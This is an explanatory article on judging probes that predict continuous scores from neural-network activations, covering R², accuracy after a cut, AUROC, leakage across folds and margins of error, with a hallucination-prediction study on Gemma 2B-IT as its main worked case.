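# Judging probes that predict a continuous score: R-squared, thresholded accuracy and effect size

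## What a probe for a continuous score is, and the two numbers reported for it

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. The property may be yes-or-no, such as whether a statement is true, or a number on a scale, such as how badly a summary departs from its source article. In the second case, the number is the probe's target score, and researchers usually judge the probe by R-squared (R²), by its accuracy after they divide the scores into high and low, or by both.

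The two numbers can give quite different impressions of the same experiment. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) predicted how strongly a language model's summaries were hallucinated. Using the same articles and internal features for both measures, they reported an R² of 0.27, which sounds weak, and an accuracy of 73%, which sounds respectable.

### Activations, probes and held-out data

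A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds to the values in it. These lists are the model's activations. Pythia-160m, a small language model, has 12 layers and produces a list of 768 numbers for each token at each layer, so a 500-token article produces about 4.6 million numbers.

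A linear probe takes some of a network's activations, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it by choosing weights that bring the sums close to target scores they already have. Because a weighted sum is such a simple calculation, a probe's success is some evidence that the activations already contained the information in an easily extracted form, but it isn't evidence that the network uses that information.

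Researchers evaluate a probe on held-out data, meaning examples they did not use to fit the probe or choose its settings. A probe with thousands of weights and only hundreds of training examples can fit nearly any set of scores, including random ones, so a good fit to the training data is little evidence that the probe will predict well on new examples. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the examples into ten equal parts, or folds, fit the probe on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Every example then has a prediction from a probe fitted without it.

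### Where continuous targets come from

A language model hallucinates when it produces plausible-sounding output that is false or that the source text does not support. One way to score hallucination is to give the source and the output to a judge model, a second neural network that returns a rating. Another is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and grade each answer against a key. If three answers in ten are wrong, the score is 0.3. With ten answers the score can take only eleven values, so this "continuous" target is rather coarse.

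A third option, which needs no answer key, is to predict the semantic entropy of a model's answers, which measures how widely the answers to one question vary in meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used this target in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, taking the measure from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other according to a separate language model, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Each group's share of the answers is its probability p, and the entropy is −Σ p log p over the groups. With natural logarithms, ten answers with one meaning give 0, ten answers with ten meanings give 2.30, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Eight answers that agree plus two that differ from them and from each other give 0.64, almost as much as the even split. Because semantic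 entropy measures uncertainty and not error, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0.

Sampling like this makes a query take five to ten times as much computation, whereas a probe estimates the entropy from a single activation vector. Kossen and colleagues took that vector either from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, or from close to the end of its answer. They split the entropy values into high and low, then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on those two labels rather than on the values themselves. They used binary labels because they ultimately wanted to predict whether an answer was correct, which is also binary, and to compare fairly with probes trained directly on correctness. The entropy probes generalized better to new tasks than the correctness probes did, though neither performed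 as well as the sampling methods. A continuous score can be split before training, as it was here, or only at evaluation.

The probe learns to predict the output of whichever instrument supplies the target. If a judge model consistently overrates one kind of summary, a good probe for its ratings will overrate that kind too, and doing so will raise the probe's R².

### R², accuracy after a cut, and AUROC

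R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a very lazy competitor that predicts the mean score every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is an example's target score, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean. Perfect prediction gives 1 and doing no better than the mean gives 0; on held-out data the figure can fall below zero.

To measure accuracy after a cut, researchers pick a value of the target score, called the cut, and label every example above it "high". The accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts on the correct side of the cut. The probe's output also needs a dividing line, called the decision threshold, which can differ from the cut. A cut at the median, called a median split, makes half of the examples "high", so always giving the same answer is right 50% of the time.

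AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "high" example above a randomly chosen "low" one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs a cut that divides the true scores into "high" and "low", but it needs no decision threshold on the predictions because only their order matters.

### The case: predicting hallucinated summaries from the article alone

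*From Noise to Narrative* is mostly about how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, respond to degraded input. Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words in texts and the patches in images, then counted how many internal features became active. The count rose most in the middle layers, where single-word shuffling activated up to 81 extra features in Pythia-160m. They call this "conceptual wandering" and suspect that it is related to hallucination. They used the probe to try to connect the two.

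They asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google, to summarize 1,006 articles concisely and stick to the text of each. The articles and the prompt came from a public leaderboard where the company Vectara ranks language models by how often they hallucinate. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 0, so each article had in effect one summary and one score.

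The score came from HHEM-2.1, Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, a network built to compare a summary with its source. In the paper's convention, 0 means no hallucination and 1 means the maximum. HHEM measures only faithfulness to the article, so a summary that repeats an error in the article should get a low score, and one that adds a true fact from elsewhere should get a high one.

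In one example from the paper's appendix, Gemma's summary of an article about a review of older people's care in Wales gave a completion date and called the review the first of its kind, though the article contained neither claim. That summary must have scored at least 0.95, since its score fell by that much when the researchers switched off ten features inside the model. Another summary reduced the story of a teenager with a rare blood cancer to a moral about staying positive. It must have scored at least 0.74 for the same reason, yet the appendix lists no invented facts in it and describes it only as vague and leaving out the illness. A high score can therefore mean that a summary invents facts, or that it says so little that the article hardly supports it. How far HHEM agrees with human readers also limits how well any probe could do. The scores still varied plenty, since the 252 worst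 summaries averaged 0.91.

#### From activations to features

Suresh and colleagues did not feed raw activations to the probe. They first translated them with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If x is the activation vector for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is a non-negative number for how strongly feature i is active, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Researchers hope the features left active correspond to concepts a person could name, which the raw numbers in x mostly do not.

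For Gemma, the researchers used publicly available autoencoders for layers 1, 7, 11, 13 and 18, with 16,384 features per layer. Each token in an article has its own feature activations, so they kept each feature's largest value across the article. This gave one row of 16,384 numbers per article. The row shows that a feature fired strongly at some point, but not where or how often.

The probe receives only information from the input, not the summary, so it could in principle make its prediction before Gemma starts writing. This makes its task harder than HHEM's, which is to check a finished summary against its source. It also means the probe can only detect features of the article that tend to go with a bad summary.

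#### Partial least squares

When there are about sixteen times as many features as articles, ordinary regression fails because infinitely many sets of weights fit the training scores perfectly, and most of them are useless on new articles. Partial least squares (PLS) avoids this problem by reducing the features to a few components before predicting the scores.

The first component is a weighted sum of all the features, with each feature weighted in proportion to its covariance with the hallucination score. Features that rise with the score get positive weights, those that fall as it rises get negative weights, and those uncorrelated with it get weights near zero. PLS then subtracts what the first component accounts for from the feature table and builds a second component from the remainder in the same way. Suresh and colleagues used four components and predicted the score with an ordinary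 regression on them. Principal component analysis also compresses a table of features, but it finds the directions in which the features vary most, whether or not those directions relate to the target.

In the paper's notation the prediction is

ĥ = X W (PᵀW)⁻¹ Qᵀ

X is the table of articles and features. W holds the weights that build the components, P records how strongly each feature is associated with each component, and Q turns the components into a score. The inverse in the middle corrects for the subtraction between steps. Everything to the right of X multiplies out to a single column of 16,384 coefficients, so the finished probe is a weighted sum of the features. It is not linear in the raw activations, because the autoencoder's encoder and the maximum over tokens are both nonlinear.

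#### What the probe achieved

Layer 11 gave the best result of the five layers, with an R² of 0.271 ± 0.010 under ten-fold cross-validation. On the simpler task of telling whether a summary's score was above or below the median, the probe's accuracy was 73.0% ± 5.3% across the ten folds. That is about 734 of the 1,006 articles correct, compared with 503 for always giving the same answer. The probe also leaves about 73% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.271), but the match with the accuracy figure is a coincidence.

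At layer 18 the probe could not predict the score above chance. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers play little part in the process that leads to hallucination. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion, because the probe used only four components built from one autoencoder's features. The signal could be gone by layer 18, or it could still be there in a form that this autoencoder or this kind of regression does not capture. The positive result at layer 11 is easier to interpret, since it shows that information about the articles related to the quality of the summaries can be recovered there.

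The researchers also tested their method on other hallucination benchmarks, which call for short or multiple-choice answers. They report that it outperformed existing detection methods on several of these, although it used only the features of the prompt. When an answer is simply right or wrong, there is no continuous score, so there is no R² to compare with the 0.271.

In an experiment with images, the researchers tried to predict when CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, would mislabel a photograph. They again fitted PLS to the pattern of active features, this time at layer 6, and got an AUROC of 0.645. Using only the number of active features in each image gave 0.648. For deliberately scrambled images, the pattern gave 0.615 and the count gave 0.613. Knowing which features were active seems to have added nothing to the prediction beyond knowing how many were.

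#### "Reliably predicted"

*From Noise to Narrative* states in its abstract that hallucinations "can be reliably predicted" from the patterns of features, and its results section uses "robustly predicted". NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, lists it with the same wording in the abstract but without referees' reports, so the listing doesn't show whether a reviewer objected to "reliably". The institute, Mila, makes a bolder claim in its own account for a general audience, *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, which states that "we can predict whether a model is about to hallucinate". That account follows the claim with a section headed "Ready for deployment" and gives neither the R² nor the accuracy.

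"Reliably" could mean that the association also appears in articles the probe was not fitted on. The cross-validation supports that reading, at least for articles from this collection and summaries by this model. It could also mean that a user can rely on the prediction for a particular summary, which is probably how a reader of the Mila text will understand it. That reading is harder to support, because the probe puts 27 in 100 summaries on the wrong side of the median and its R² of 0.27 leaves 73% of the variance in the score unexplained.

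## Computing R² on held-out data

This example uses six invented summaries, few enough to compute R² by hand. Their hallucination scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the mean is 0.5. Probes A and B predict these scores, and neither was trained on any of the six summaries.

| True score | Probe A | A's error | Probe B | B's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
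| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Predicting 0.5 for every summary gives squared errors that add up to 0.70. Probe A's add up to 0.51, so

R² = 1 − 0.51 / 0.70 = 0.271

The invented numbers for probe A give an R² that matches the 0.271 Suresh and colleagues reported for layer 11, so they give some idea of what predictions with that R² can look like. Probe A's predictions all lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and it misses the scores of the best and worst summaries by 0.4 each.

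Probe B's squared errors add up to 0.99, which gives an R² of 1 − 0.99/0.70 = −0.41. R² can be negative, despite its name, because the formula subtracts a ratio from one. The ratio is above one whenever the probe's squared errors add up to more than those of the constant guess.

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, call the constant guess the "null model" and note that R² on held-out data has no lower limit. When they predicted traits of about 60 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, they got an R² of 0.72 for the width of one leaf and −0.02 for the width of the roots. A value at or below zero can mean that the features contain too little information, that the model is the wrong kind, or that there are too few examples to fit it well. Too few examples could also explain why the layer 18 probe in the hallucination study did no better than chance.

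### Why R² on the training data is worthless here

With 1,006 articles, far fewer than 16,384 features are enough to make a training R² worthless. Ordinary regression on p columns of random numbers and n articles gives an average training R² of p/(n − 1). Here, 272 random columns would give an average training R² of 0.27, and 1,005 would give exactly 1. On new articles, such a probe does worse than always predicting the mean score. With 500 columns of normally distributed noise, the training R² would average about 0.50 and the R² on new articles about −1.

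Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, ran into this with 768 internal values from a model that predicts the consequences of a simulated robot's movements. Probes with no penalty on large weights gave strongly negative R² for some of the target quantities. The remedy was ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σw²

When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. When λ is very large, all the weights shrink towards zero, the predictions approach the mean, and the held-out R² is near 0. At intermediate values, the penalty mostly shrinks the weights on combinations of features that hardly vary across the training articles. Ordinary regression needs very large weights to use such small differences, and those weights amplify noise in new articles.

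PLS can overfit even with the four components used in the hallucination study, because it uses the scores to build them from 16,384 features. If those features were independent random numbers, the first component alone would fit arbitrary scores for 1,006 articles with a training R² of about 0.94, or 16,384 / (16,384 + 1,006). Each feature would have a small chance covariance with the scores, and thousands of these would add up. Real features overlap and are mostly zero, so the true figure would be different, but a high training R² from PLS is no more believable than one from ordinary regression. Ridge and PLS can both improve predictions on new articles, but checking whether they did requires testing them on new articles.

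Researchers must also choose λ or the number of components without looking at the test scores. Vakalis set aside part of the training data for this. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used cross-validation to choose among nine penalties between 0.001 and 100,000. A researcher who tries nine penalties on the test set and reports the best result is, in a small way, training on the test set. Picking the best layer on the test set has the same problem.

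### Three quantities that share the name

Researchers use "R²" for at least three quantities. The one computed above is the coefficient of determination. Another is the square of Pearson's correlation r, which measures how closely the predictions and scores follow some straight line, so adding a constant to every prediction or doubling them all doesn't change r. The third is the R² that a probe reaches after recalibration, which means fitting a correction to improve its predictions.

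r² can be much higher than R². Probe B's predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the scores, so r² is 0.78, but R² is −0.41. The probe puts the summaries in nearly the right order, but its predictions are too high by 0.35 on average and spread only half as widely as the scores.

The gap between the two figures has an exact formula. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves that the mean squared error is the sum of three terms:

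(gap between the means)² + (gap between the standard deviations)² + 2 σ_y σ_ŷ (1 − r)

Here σ_y is the standard deviation of the scores and σ_ŷ that of the predictions. Dividing by the variance of the scores and rearranging gives

R² = r² − (r − s)² − b²

where s is σ_ŷ/σ_y, and b is the gap between the means measured in standard deviations of the score. For probe B this comes to 0.784 − 0.149 − 1.050, or about −0.41, so the shift in the mean does most of the damage. The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz split forecast errors in the same way in 1969, into what *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) lists as mean, slope and residual components.

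R² can therefore never exceed r², and the two are equal only if b is zero and s equals r. A well-scaled probe with an R² of 0.27 has an r of 0.52, so its predictions should vary only about half as much as the scores do, even though they will seem to cover too narrow a range on a plot. Rescaling them to vary as much as the scores do would cut R² from 0.27 to 0.04.

Recalibration removes some or all of these penalties, depending on the correction. Subtracting 0.35 from each of probe B's predictions raises its R² to 0.64. Fitting a straight line from predictions to scores raises it to 0.78, which equals r². *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can fit any curve that never decreases. The procedure sorts the examples by prediction and, where neighbours' true scores are in the wrong order, predicts their average for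 each. For probe B, it groups the summaries scoring 0.2 and 0.4 at 0.3 and those scoring 0.6 and 0.8 at 0.7, which raises R² to 0.94.

The correction raises R² from −0.41 to 0.94 without improving the probe. Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) object in *Beware of R2* that a result is no longer a test if the correction was fitted to the test scores, and with six examples they are clearly right. Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting the correction on separate data, and the resulting R² then fairly describes the probe and its correction together.

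Mix-ups of this kind appear in published papers. In *Do you know your r2?*, Avdeef (2020) re-examined a plot from one of his earlier papers comparing predicted and measured solubility for 28 substances. His plotting software gave an "Rsqr" of 0.26 because it removed the average error first. The coefficient of determination was 0.07, and a standard correlation function gave 0.45. For a set of large molecules in another paper, r² was 0.48 and R² was −3.82. Suresh and colleagues call their 0.271 a coefficient of determination, so it is presumably R² in the strict sense.

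Squaring r also removes its sign, which can make a useless probe look perfect in leave-one-out cross-validation. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and predicts the mean of its training scores. When the summary scoring 0.0 is held out, the probe predicts 0.6, the average of the other five. When the summary scoring 1.0 is held out, it predicts 0.4. The prediction falls linearly as the true score rises, so r is −1 and r² is 1. R² is −0.44, which describes the probe's performance much better.

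### When rank correlation or absolute error serves better

Someone who has time to check only the most suspicious summaries needs them in the right order and can ignore the scale. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It replaces both the scores and the predictions by their ranks and correlates those. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an example's two ranks. Probe B puts four summaries one place out, which gives 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Probe A, after an adjustment for its tied predictions, gets 0.65. So A is the better probe by R² and B is the better one by rank, and which to prefer depends on the job.

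Alexander and colleagues report an R² of only 0.17 on 154 test compounds for their model of the melting points of ionic liquids. The R² was low because the model's low predictions were too low and its high ones too high. Its rank correlation was 0.66, and they suggest it could still help chemists find the compounds with the lowest or highest melting points.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. *A systematic study of key elements underlying molecular property prediction* notes that measures built on squared errors are more sensitive to outliers. One error of 0.9 counts as much as 81 errors of 0.1 when errors are squared, but only as much as nine when they are not. Absolute error is the better choice when a few extreme scores, perhaps from a judge model that misread the text, would otherwise dominate the result. It is also easy to explain because it is in the same units as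 the score.

Mean absolute error can be misleadingly low when most scores are the same. If 80% of summaries score 0 and the rest score 1, a probe that always predicts 0 has a mean absolute error of just 0.2, while always predicting the mean, 0.2, gives an error of 0.32. A report of mean absolute error should therefore include the error from always predicting the median, whereas R² already includes a baseline comparison.

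### The reference mean and the folds

The denominator of R² uses a mean, which can come from the test scores or the training scores. Alexander and colleagues recommend the test mean, which is simple and gives the lowest R². Others prefer the training mean, since the test mean would not be available to a real null model in advance. Hawinkel and colleagues define their null model this way.

In a random split of 1,006 articles the two means are nearly equal, but they can differ a lot when the test data come from a different source. Suppose the training scores behind probe A averaged 0.3, while the six test summaries average 0.5. A null model that predicts 0.3 has squared errors that add up to 0.94, which raises probe A's R² from 0.27 to 0.46. Against that null model, a constant prediction of 0.5 would get an R² of 0.26, although it can't tell one test summary from another. A paper that tests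 a probe on a new dataset should state which mean it used.

Researchers using cross-validation must also choose whether to pool the predictions from all folds and compute R² once, or compute it within each fold and average the results. Suppose probe A's six predictions came from three folds of two, which paired the scores 0.0 with 0.2, 0.4 with 0.6, and 0.8 with 1.0. The scores barely vary within each fold, so the denominator in the R² formula is tiny. The three R² values are −11.5, 0.5 and −11.5, which average −7.5. Pooling the same predictions gives an R² of 0.271.

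That split is deliberately extreme, but Hawinkel and colleagues also found the bias in simulations with 20 to 100 examples and one predictor. Pooled R² was unbiased, but the average of the folds' R² values, each computed against that fold's own variance, was far too low in small samples and still somewhat low at 100 examples. Suresh and colleagues report a standard deviation with their R², which suggests they averaged over folds or repeated runs. With about 100 articles in each fold, the bias should be small, and if anything it would make their probe look slightly worse than it is.

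### Keeping related examples on the same side

A random split is fair only if the examples are unrelated. Suppose a researcher samples two summaries of every article and splits the summaries at random into ten folds. For about nine in ten test summaries, the other summary of the same article is in the training data. The probe's features come only from the article, so they are identical for both summaries. If the two summaries' scores correlate at 0.8, a probe that memorises the training summary's score and repeats it for the test summary gets an R² of 0.6 on those examples, even though it has learned nothing that would help with a new article.

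The remedy is a grouped split, which assigns all the examples from one article to the same fold. Suresh and colleagues had only one summary per article, so this leak could not occur, though several articles about the same event could cause a milder one. Examples that share a prompt need the same grouping. If a dataset has fifty answers to each of twenty questions, only the questions are independent, and a probe can do well by learning which questions usually get bad answers.

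This problem is especially serious in recordings and robot data, because consecutive moments are near-duplicates. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed a model that controls a robot arm, using 66,931 time steps from 400 episodes of about 167 steps each. Shuffling the steps before splitting such data would leave most test steps with an almost identical neighbour in the training set. In one comparison, Vakalis held out 16 whole episodes and tested on 1,552 moments from them. Similarity over time can also make the target too easy to predict. Molinari and colleagues point out that an R² above zero for the robot's next state would be trivial, since the next state is so much like the present one, so they trained their probes to predict the change instead.

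Which group to hold out depends on the claim. Shen and colleagues took up to 15 short frames from each recorded utterance and split them so that every speaker appeared in both the training and held-out data. This was reasonable for their purpose because speaker identity was an input to their regression, and a speaker missing from the training data would have had no weight. Their figures therefore apply to new frames from speakers in the training data. To claim that a probe works on new speakers, a researcher would have to hold out all the frames from some speakers.

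Test scores can also leak through feature selection. This happens, for example, if a researcher picks the ten features that correlate best with the score across all 1,006 articles and then runs cross-validation. If the features were 16,384 columns of independent random numbers, the ten best would each have a correlation of about 0.12 with the score by chance. Because the selection used the test folds too, these chance correlations would also appear there, and the "held-out" R² would be roughly 0.1 with no signal in the data. Repeating the selection inside each set of training folds removes the leak.

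### Why R² depends on the spread of the scores

Even a clean R² describes a probe together with a test set. Split the variance of the scores into the part that a well-scaled probe predicts, S, and the part it misses, E. Then

R² = S / (S + E)

If the total variance of the score is scaled to 1, a probe with an R² of 0.271 has a signal variance S of 0.271 and an error variance E of 0.729. In a more varied collection of articles, S might double while E stays the same and a given change in the probe's prediction still goes with the same change in the score. R² would then rise to 0.542/1.271, or about 0.43. In a more uniform collection with half the original signal variance, it would fall to about 0.16. The probe is equally accurate for any single article in all three cases.

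Alexander and colleagues show the same effect in a plot. They extend a dataset over a wider range while keeping the fitted line and the errors identical, and R² rises from 0.49 to 0.79. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, stays the same. RMSE is in the units of the score, and they advise researchers to report it alongside R² because it doesn't change with the range.

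A researcher can raise R² unintentionally, for instance by keeping only the clearly faithful and clearly hallucinated summaries. Summaries from a better model than Gemma 2B-IT would have scores bunched near 0, so a probe for that model could make smaller errors and still have an R² much lower than 0.27.

Changing the denominator helps a little. Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni (2016), in *Beware of Unreliable Q2!*, compared five versions of R² for test data against four mathematical principles, and only one satisfied them all. It divides the mean squared error on the test set by the variance of the training scores, so the spread of the test scores no longer affects the denominator. But studies with different training data still have different denominators.

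Comparisons within one dataset are safer. In the hallucination study, the probes at all five layers predicted the same 1,006 scores, so a higher R² at layer 11 than at layer 18 means smaller squared errors. Equally accurate probes could get an R² of 0.27 in that study and 0.40 in a paper that used different articles, a different summarizer or a different judge model. To compare accuracy across the two papers, a reader needs the RMSE and the standard deviation of the scores from both, and the scores have to measure the same thing on the same scale.

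## Putting a margin of error on the result

If Suresh and colleagues had drawn a different 1,006 articles from the same source, their R² would not have been exactly 0.271. A margin of error estimates how much it might have differed. The "± 0.010" they report with the figure may not be a margin of error, because researchers use "±" after a cross-validated score for several different quantities.

### What the "±" can mean

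The margin of error may be the standard deviation over folds, which shows how much R² varies from one fold to another. That variation depends mostly on the size of the folds, so switching from ten folds to twenty will widen it, although the overall result is no less certain.

The margin of error may instead be the standard deviation over repeated splits. The researcher divides the same articles into new folds several times and runs the whole cross-validation each time. Because the articles never change, the spread measures only how much the result depends on the random split.

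Most readers probably take "±" to mean a standard error, which estimates how much the overall R² would vary between fresh sets of 1,006 articles. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result. For a well-scaled probe, the usual large-sample formula is

SE(R²) ≈ 2r(1 − R²) / √n

The standard error of r² is approximately 2r(1 − r²)/√n. This is the standard error of the correlation, (1 − r²)/√n, multiplied by 2r, because a small change in r changes r² by 2r times as much. The formula assumes that the scores and predictions are roughly normally distributed and that the probe was fitted beforehand on other data. With r = 0.52 and n = 1,006, r² is 0.27, its standard error is 0.024, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.32. For an accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

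| | R² of 0.271 | Accuracy of 73.0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected spread over folds of about 100 | 0.076 | 4.4 points |
| Expected standard error, all 1,006 articles | 0.024 | 1.4 points |
| "±" given by Suresh and colleagues | 0.010 | 5.3 points |

The 5.3 points are consistent with a spread over folds, which is how the paper describes them. The 0.010 is far too small for that. If the ten folds gave independent and roughly normal values, the chance of them falling so close together would be less than one in a million. The 0.010 also looks too small for a standard error. It seems most likely to be a spread over repeated splits, but the caption calls it only "one standard deviation" and doesn't specify what it was computed over. The paper links to its code, which should show how it was calculated.

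So the two margins probably measure different things, and neither is the one a reader wants. A reader who takes them at face value will think the R² is more certain than it is and the accuracy less certain than it is.

### Why folds are not independent

The formula treats the probe as fixed, but cross-validation fits ten probes to overlapping data. Any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. Each article helps to train nine of the ten probes, so a few odd articles can push nearly all the probes in the same direction.

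Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, work out what this does to the margin of error. With n examples in K folds, the variance of the average error is

a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

where a₁ is the variance of a single example's error, a₂ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two errors in different folds. The ordinary calculation keeps only a₁/n. With 1,006 articles and ten folds, the three terms are about 0.001a₁, 0.1a₂ and 0.9a₃. If a₃ were just a thousandth of a₁, the true variance would be nearly double the ordinary estimate. Nor can a researcher simply measure the covariances and correct for them. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of this variance exists from a single run of cross-validation.

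The effect was large in one simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. Widening the hallucination probe's interval by the same factor would make it run from 0.20 to 0.35. This is only an illustration, because the problem tends to shrink as examples are added. With 20 features and ordinary regression, the standard intervals worked well from about 400 examples. The hallucination study had more than 400 articles, but it also had 16,384 features.

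Their remedy is to hold out one fold, cross-validate on the other nine to estimate the error, and compare this estimate with the actual error on the held-out fold. Part of the gap is noise from the fold's limited size, so they subtract that part from the squared gap and average the remainder over many random splits. In a similar simulation with 90 examples, this cut the share of misses from 28% to 13%.

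Bates and colleagues also prove that, for ordinary regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size, rather than the error of the model fitted to one particular dataset. An R² of 0.271 is therefore better read as a measure of the method than of one set of coefficients.

### Bootstrapping the independent units

A bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling the data, without assuming normal distributions. The simplest version uses the held-out predictions:

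1. Draw 1,006 articles at random from the 1,006, with replacement. Some will appear more than once and about 37% will not appear.
2. Compute R² on the drawn articles, using their own mean.
3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 2,000 values as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

This leaves out the variation from training on different articles. Refitting the probe to each drawn set includes that variation, with a grouped split to keep all copies of an article in the same fold.

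In small samples, the standard error can depend a lot on the method used to estimate it. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted the number of seeds on 62 rapeseed plants with an R² of 0.42. Their bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.11, while a method that uses the corrected cross-validation variance gave 0.20. The large-sample formula would give 0.10.

If the data need a grouped split, step 1 should draw whole groups. *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations for an answer, such as the antonym of a word, are a weighted sum of those for the question and a separator. Its 1,000 examples came from 200 prompts, five from each. If squared errors within a prompt correlated at 0.5, the 1,000 examples would be equivalent to about 333 independent ones, since 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333. Drawing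 single examples instead of whole prompts would then make the margins about 40% too narrow.

For their robot recordings, Molinari and colleagues drew blocks of consecutive time steps, with a block length of the cube root of the number of steps. That is roughly 13 steps, while an average episode lasts 167. Even moments far apart in an episode share a scene and a task, so drawing whole episodes would be safer. But each test set has only about 15 episodes' worth of steps, and the margins would probably be much wider.

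### Testing against shuffled scores

A permutation test estimates how often a probe would do this well if the activations had nothing to do with the scores:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record R².
2. Shuffle the scores among the articles and leave the activations alone.
3. Run the whole procedure again, including any choice of layer or penalty, and record R².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times and count the shuffled runs, k, that match or beat the real R². The p-value is (k + 1)/1,001.

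Molinari and colleagues used 100 shuffles, so the smallest p-value this formula could give was 1/101, just under 0.01. All 123 probes they tested passed at that level. They also report an overall p-value below 0.0001, but many of the probes share the same episodes, so they are not 123 separate pieces of evidence.

To save computation, they kept the penalties chosen for the real scores instead of choosing new ones after each shuffle. This can make the test too easy to pass. Penalties chosen for shuffled scores would tend to be heavy, which keeps R² near 0. With lighter penalties, the shuffled R² can fall well below 0, making it easier for the real R² to exceed it.

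The same effect means a permutation test does not test whether R² is above 0. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that when the features are useless, the expected R² is below 0. A probe with an R² of −0.05 might therefore pass the permutation test if its features carry some information about the scores. Hawinkel and colleagues test whether R² is above 0 by dividing it by its standard error and comparing the result with a normal distribution.

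### Comparing two probes on the same examples

Suppose a probe at one layer has an R² of 0.271 and a probe at another has 0.240, both on the same 1,006 articles. Each has a standard error of about 0.024, so their confidence intervals overlap heavily. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.034, which is larger than the difference of 0.031.

But the two probes' results are correlated, since an article that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the two R² estimates correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.024 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.011, and the gap of 0.031 is nearly three standard errors. A paired comparison takes this correlation into account. For each article, the researcher subtracts one probe's squared error from the other's, then averages these differences and divides by the variance of the scores to get the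 difference in R². To get its margin of error, the researcher can bootstrap the articles and compute both R² values on every draw. Checking whether the probes' separate intervals overlap would miss many real differences.

### Choosing the best layer

Suppose probes at five layers all have a true R² of 0.25, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.024. The best of the five estimates will average about 0.28. If the researcher also tries ten token positions and nine penalties at each layer, the best of the 450 combinations will average about 0.32. With only 100 articles, the best of the 450 would average about 0.47. These figures are rough upper limits, because the errors of probes tested on the same articles tend to be correlated.

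The 0.271 is the best result from five layers. Under the same assumptions, picking the best layer inflates the result by at most 0.03, and probably much less, because layer 18's result was too low for it to be picked.

Lee and Vijayan measured how much selection raises R². They computed R² at every layer for each of 30 directions in the activations, then averaged the three highest values. When they shuffled the answers and picked the top three again, the average was 0.01 or 0.02. For one regression with two inputs and 1,000 examples, chance alone should give a training R² of about 0.002, so picking the highest values seems to have multiplied it several times over. Selection could easily explain an R² of 0.02, but it can't explain their result, because the real data gave between 0.65 and 0.99.

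Selection can also bias a comparison. Molinari and colleagues compared the best probe on OpenVLA's activations, chosen from up to 16 combinations of layer, probe type and input, with the best of two probes on the model's input embeddings. Unless they picked the winners on validation data, the activation probes had more chances to score well by luck.

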